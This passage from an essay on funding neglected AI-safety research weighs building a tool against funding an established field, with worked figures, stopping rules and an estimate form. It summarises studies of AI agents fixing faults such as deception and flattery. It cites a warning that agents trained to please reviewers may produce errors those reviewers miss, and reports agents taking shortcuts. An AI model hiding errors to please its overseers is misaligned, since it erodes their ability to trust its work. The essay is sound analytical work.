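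The funder has to apply the same cut-off to money from followers. If she assumes that research is useless after year five and the $20 million would arrive in year six, she can't count it.

### What automated research changes

AI systems can do a growing share of AI research, which might make starting a new field much cheaper. So far the evidence is stronger for fields that already have benchmarks.

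Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, people supplied three to five benchmarks. Five agents then proposed training methods, tried them on small models, read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had also proposed methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

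The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also report agents outperforming people at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. That problem also has a score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that without benchmarks their agents would have nothing to improve against. Anthropic's blog published the study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower title describes the result better.

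Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer each one's central question. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, and they finished with more than half of the money unspent. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

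This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Still, starting a new field looks more like the task in their experiment than like raising a score, because someone has to decide what to measure before an agent can improve it.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides a little direct evidence about designing measures. Si, Chu and colleagues gave agents the background reading for published papers and checked how much of each paper's main idea they recovered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.49 for papers that analysed data, 0.32 for papers that proposed methods and 0.18 for papers about benchmarks and evaluation. When the agents planned experiments, they tended to choose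 standard measures over ones designed for the question. But there were only 20 papers of each type, and the main model was the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, chosen so that it wouldn't already know the papers. A low score also means only that an agent's idea differed from the human one, and the agent's idea could have been better.

Cheaper tools may also be harder to trust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding how well a measurable proxy reflects what researchers care about. Agents trained to please human reviewers are likely to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Judging whether a simulated company behaves enough like a real one is this kind of task, so an agent could produce a convincing simulator of a race between developers that has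 errors nobody notices.

The effect on the funder's decision depends on which costs fall. Here are four possibilities for her $10 million, again with imaginary numbers:

| What automation does | Established field | Build first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.132 |
| Halves the cost of the tool | 0.10 | 0.176 |
| Doubles the yield of the established field, and of the neglected problem once it has a tool | 0.20 | 0.264 |
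| Doubles the yield of the established field only | 0.20 | 0.174 |

Halving the cost of the tool would make building it worthwhile for the funder with $5 million, who would get 0.066 points instead of 0.05. Doubling both yields would make all the research more valuable but wouldn't change which option is better. If the tool helped only the established field, building first would become the worse option.

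The third row seems most plausible for interactions between software agents, because a computer can run and score a simulated market in minutes. The last row is a serious possibility for races between real companies or citizens' influence over the state, because an agent can analyse data on either but can't test 150 different laws on a country and keep the best.

Even for software agents, the tool may cost more than it seems. When Chen and colleagues had agents develop methods against a single benchmark, the methods did not generalise. A funder who wants automated researchers to work on collusion should therefore budget for several different tests of it, plus one that the agents never see.

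### How the calculation goes wrong

Many plans have no stopping rule, an agreed point at which the funder gives up on the tool. The $10 million example depends on having one. If the tool fails and she keeps spending on the neglected problem, the last $6 million achieves 0.012 points instead of 0.06, and the expected result of building the tool falls from 0.132 to 0.098. This is slightly less than she would achieve by funding the established field, so she shouldn't build the tool if she knows she would keep spending after it failed.

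This mistake is usually visible in the proposal, which either has no date by which the tool must pass a test or has the people building the tool decide whether it has passed. Schmidt Sciences avoids part of the problem in the joint call by paying for projects one year at a time and making later payments depend on progress. It makes exceptions because some universities can't hire a researcher until they have several years of salary in hand. A funder who makes such a commitment should count that money as already spent when calculating what she could save by stopping.

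A rule can also stop a project too soon. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made this mistake. If the funder's test wrongly rejects half of the tools that work, the expected result of building is 0.096, again worse than that of the established field. She should ask beforehand how likely a working tool is to pass.

Measuring success by the number of papers makes it hard to see when a tool has failed. Peer review is not much of a safeguard, because it is inconsistent even for papers written by people. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. As agents make papers easier to write, the number of papers will become an even weaker measure of success. If a failed tool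 looks successful and followers move $20 million to the neglected problem as a result, their money achieves 0.16 points less than it would have where it was.

An estimator can spot this by checking whether the plan describes what someone outside the field will do differently. For example, a plan for a system that verifies safety tests might include at least two developers letting outsiders use the system. A plan that lists only publications, workshops and downloads describes no such change.

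The hardest error to catch is a probability that somebody chose to fit the conclusion. The break-even point is 17%, so an advocate needs to claim only a 20% chance of success and a sceptic only a 10% chance. Both sound reasonable, and one failed tool won't prove either of them wrong. It is a bad sign if the probability is just above the break-even point, and a worse one if it rises when a later draft raises the cost of the tool.

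The best protection is to write the probability down before calculating anything. Both studies of automated research did something similar. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a document that the agents couldn't change after seeing the score. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that reviewers would at least weakly accept a paper, and most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. Without the record, they could easily have remembered being right about both the shortcuts and the errors.

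A funder who keeps such records for ten or twenty tools can also check her own estimates. If she gave each tool a 30% chance of working and only one in twenty did, she should use a much lower number next time.

### A form for recording an estimate

The entries in the right-hand column are imaginary and follow the $10 million example. Whoever fills in the form should complete everything above "Result" before doing the calculation.

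| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem, and what it leaves out | Leading developers cut safety tests short because a rival may launch first. Leaves out races between states. |
| Total spent so far | $3 million, mostly on simulations and policy papers |
| Money and period under consideration | $10 million over five years |
| Why few people work on it | Two researchers left because they couldn't check what companies told them. No well-equipped team has tried and failed. |
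| Would the parties hold back if they could check on one another? | Probably. Three of five developers said so in private interviews. |
| Best other use of the money | An established field, at 0.01 points per $1 million |
| Yield today, and with the tool | 0.002 and 0.05 points per $1 million |
| The tool, its cost and how long it takes | A system that lets outsiders verify which tests a company ran; $4 million; two years |
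| Chance that it works | 0.75 that the team can build it × 0.4 that the problem is tool-limited = 0.3. Written down on 3 March. |
| Who gave these figures, and what they stand to gain | Four researchers, one of whom would run the project, and two competition economists with no stake in it |
| What the remaining money would pay for | Trials with three developers, and a study of which rules lengthen testing: $6 million |
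| First check | End of year 2. A cooperating company secretly skips ten promised tests, and the system has to catch at least eight. |
| Second check | End of year 3. At least two developers have agreed to let outsiders use the system. |
| If it fails a check | An outside panel decides, and the unspent money goes to the established field. |
| Other people's money | None in the main result. One funder has said in writing that she would add $3 million after the second check. |
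| Deadline | Building wins if dangerous systems are at least three years and eight months away. |
| Automated research | Assumed to change nothing. If it doubled the yield of the established field only, building would lose. |
| Result | 0.132 points for building first, against 0.10. Falls to 0.125 if the second check uses up $2 million. |
| Break-even probability | 0.17 |
| What would reverse the decision | Fewer than $3.3 million worth of good projects once the tool works, or a developer that refuses any outside access |
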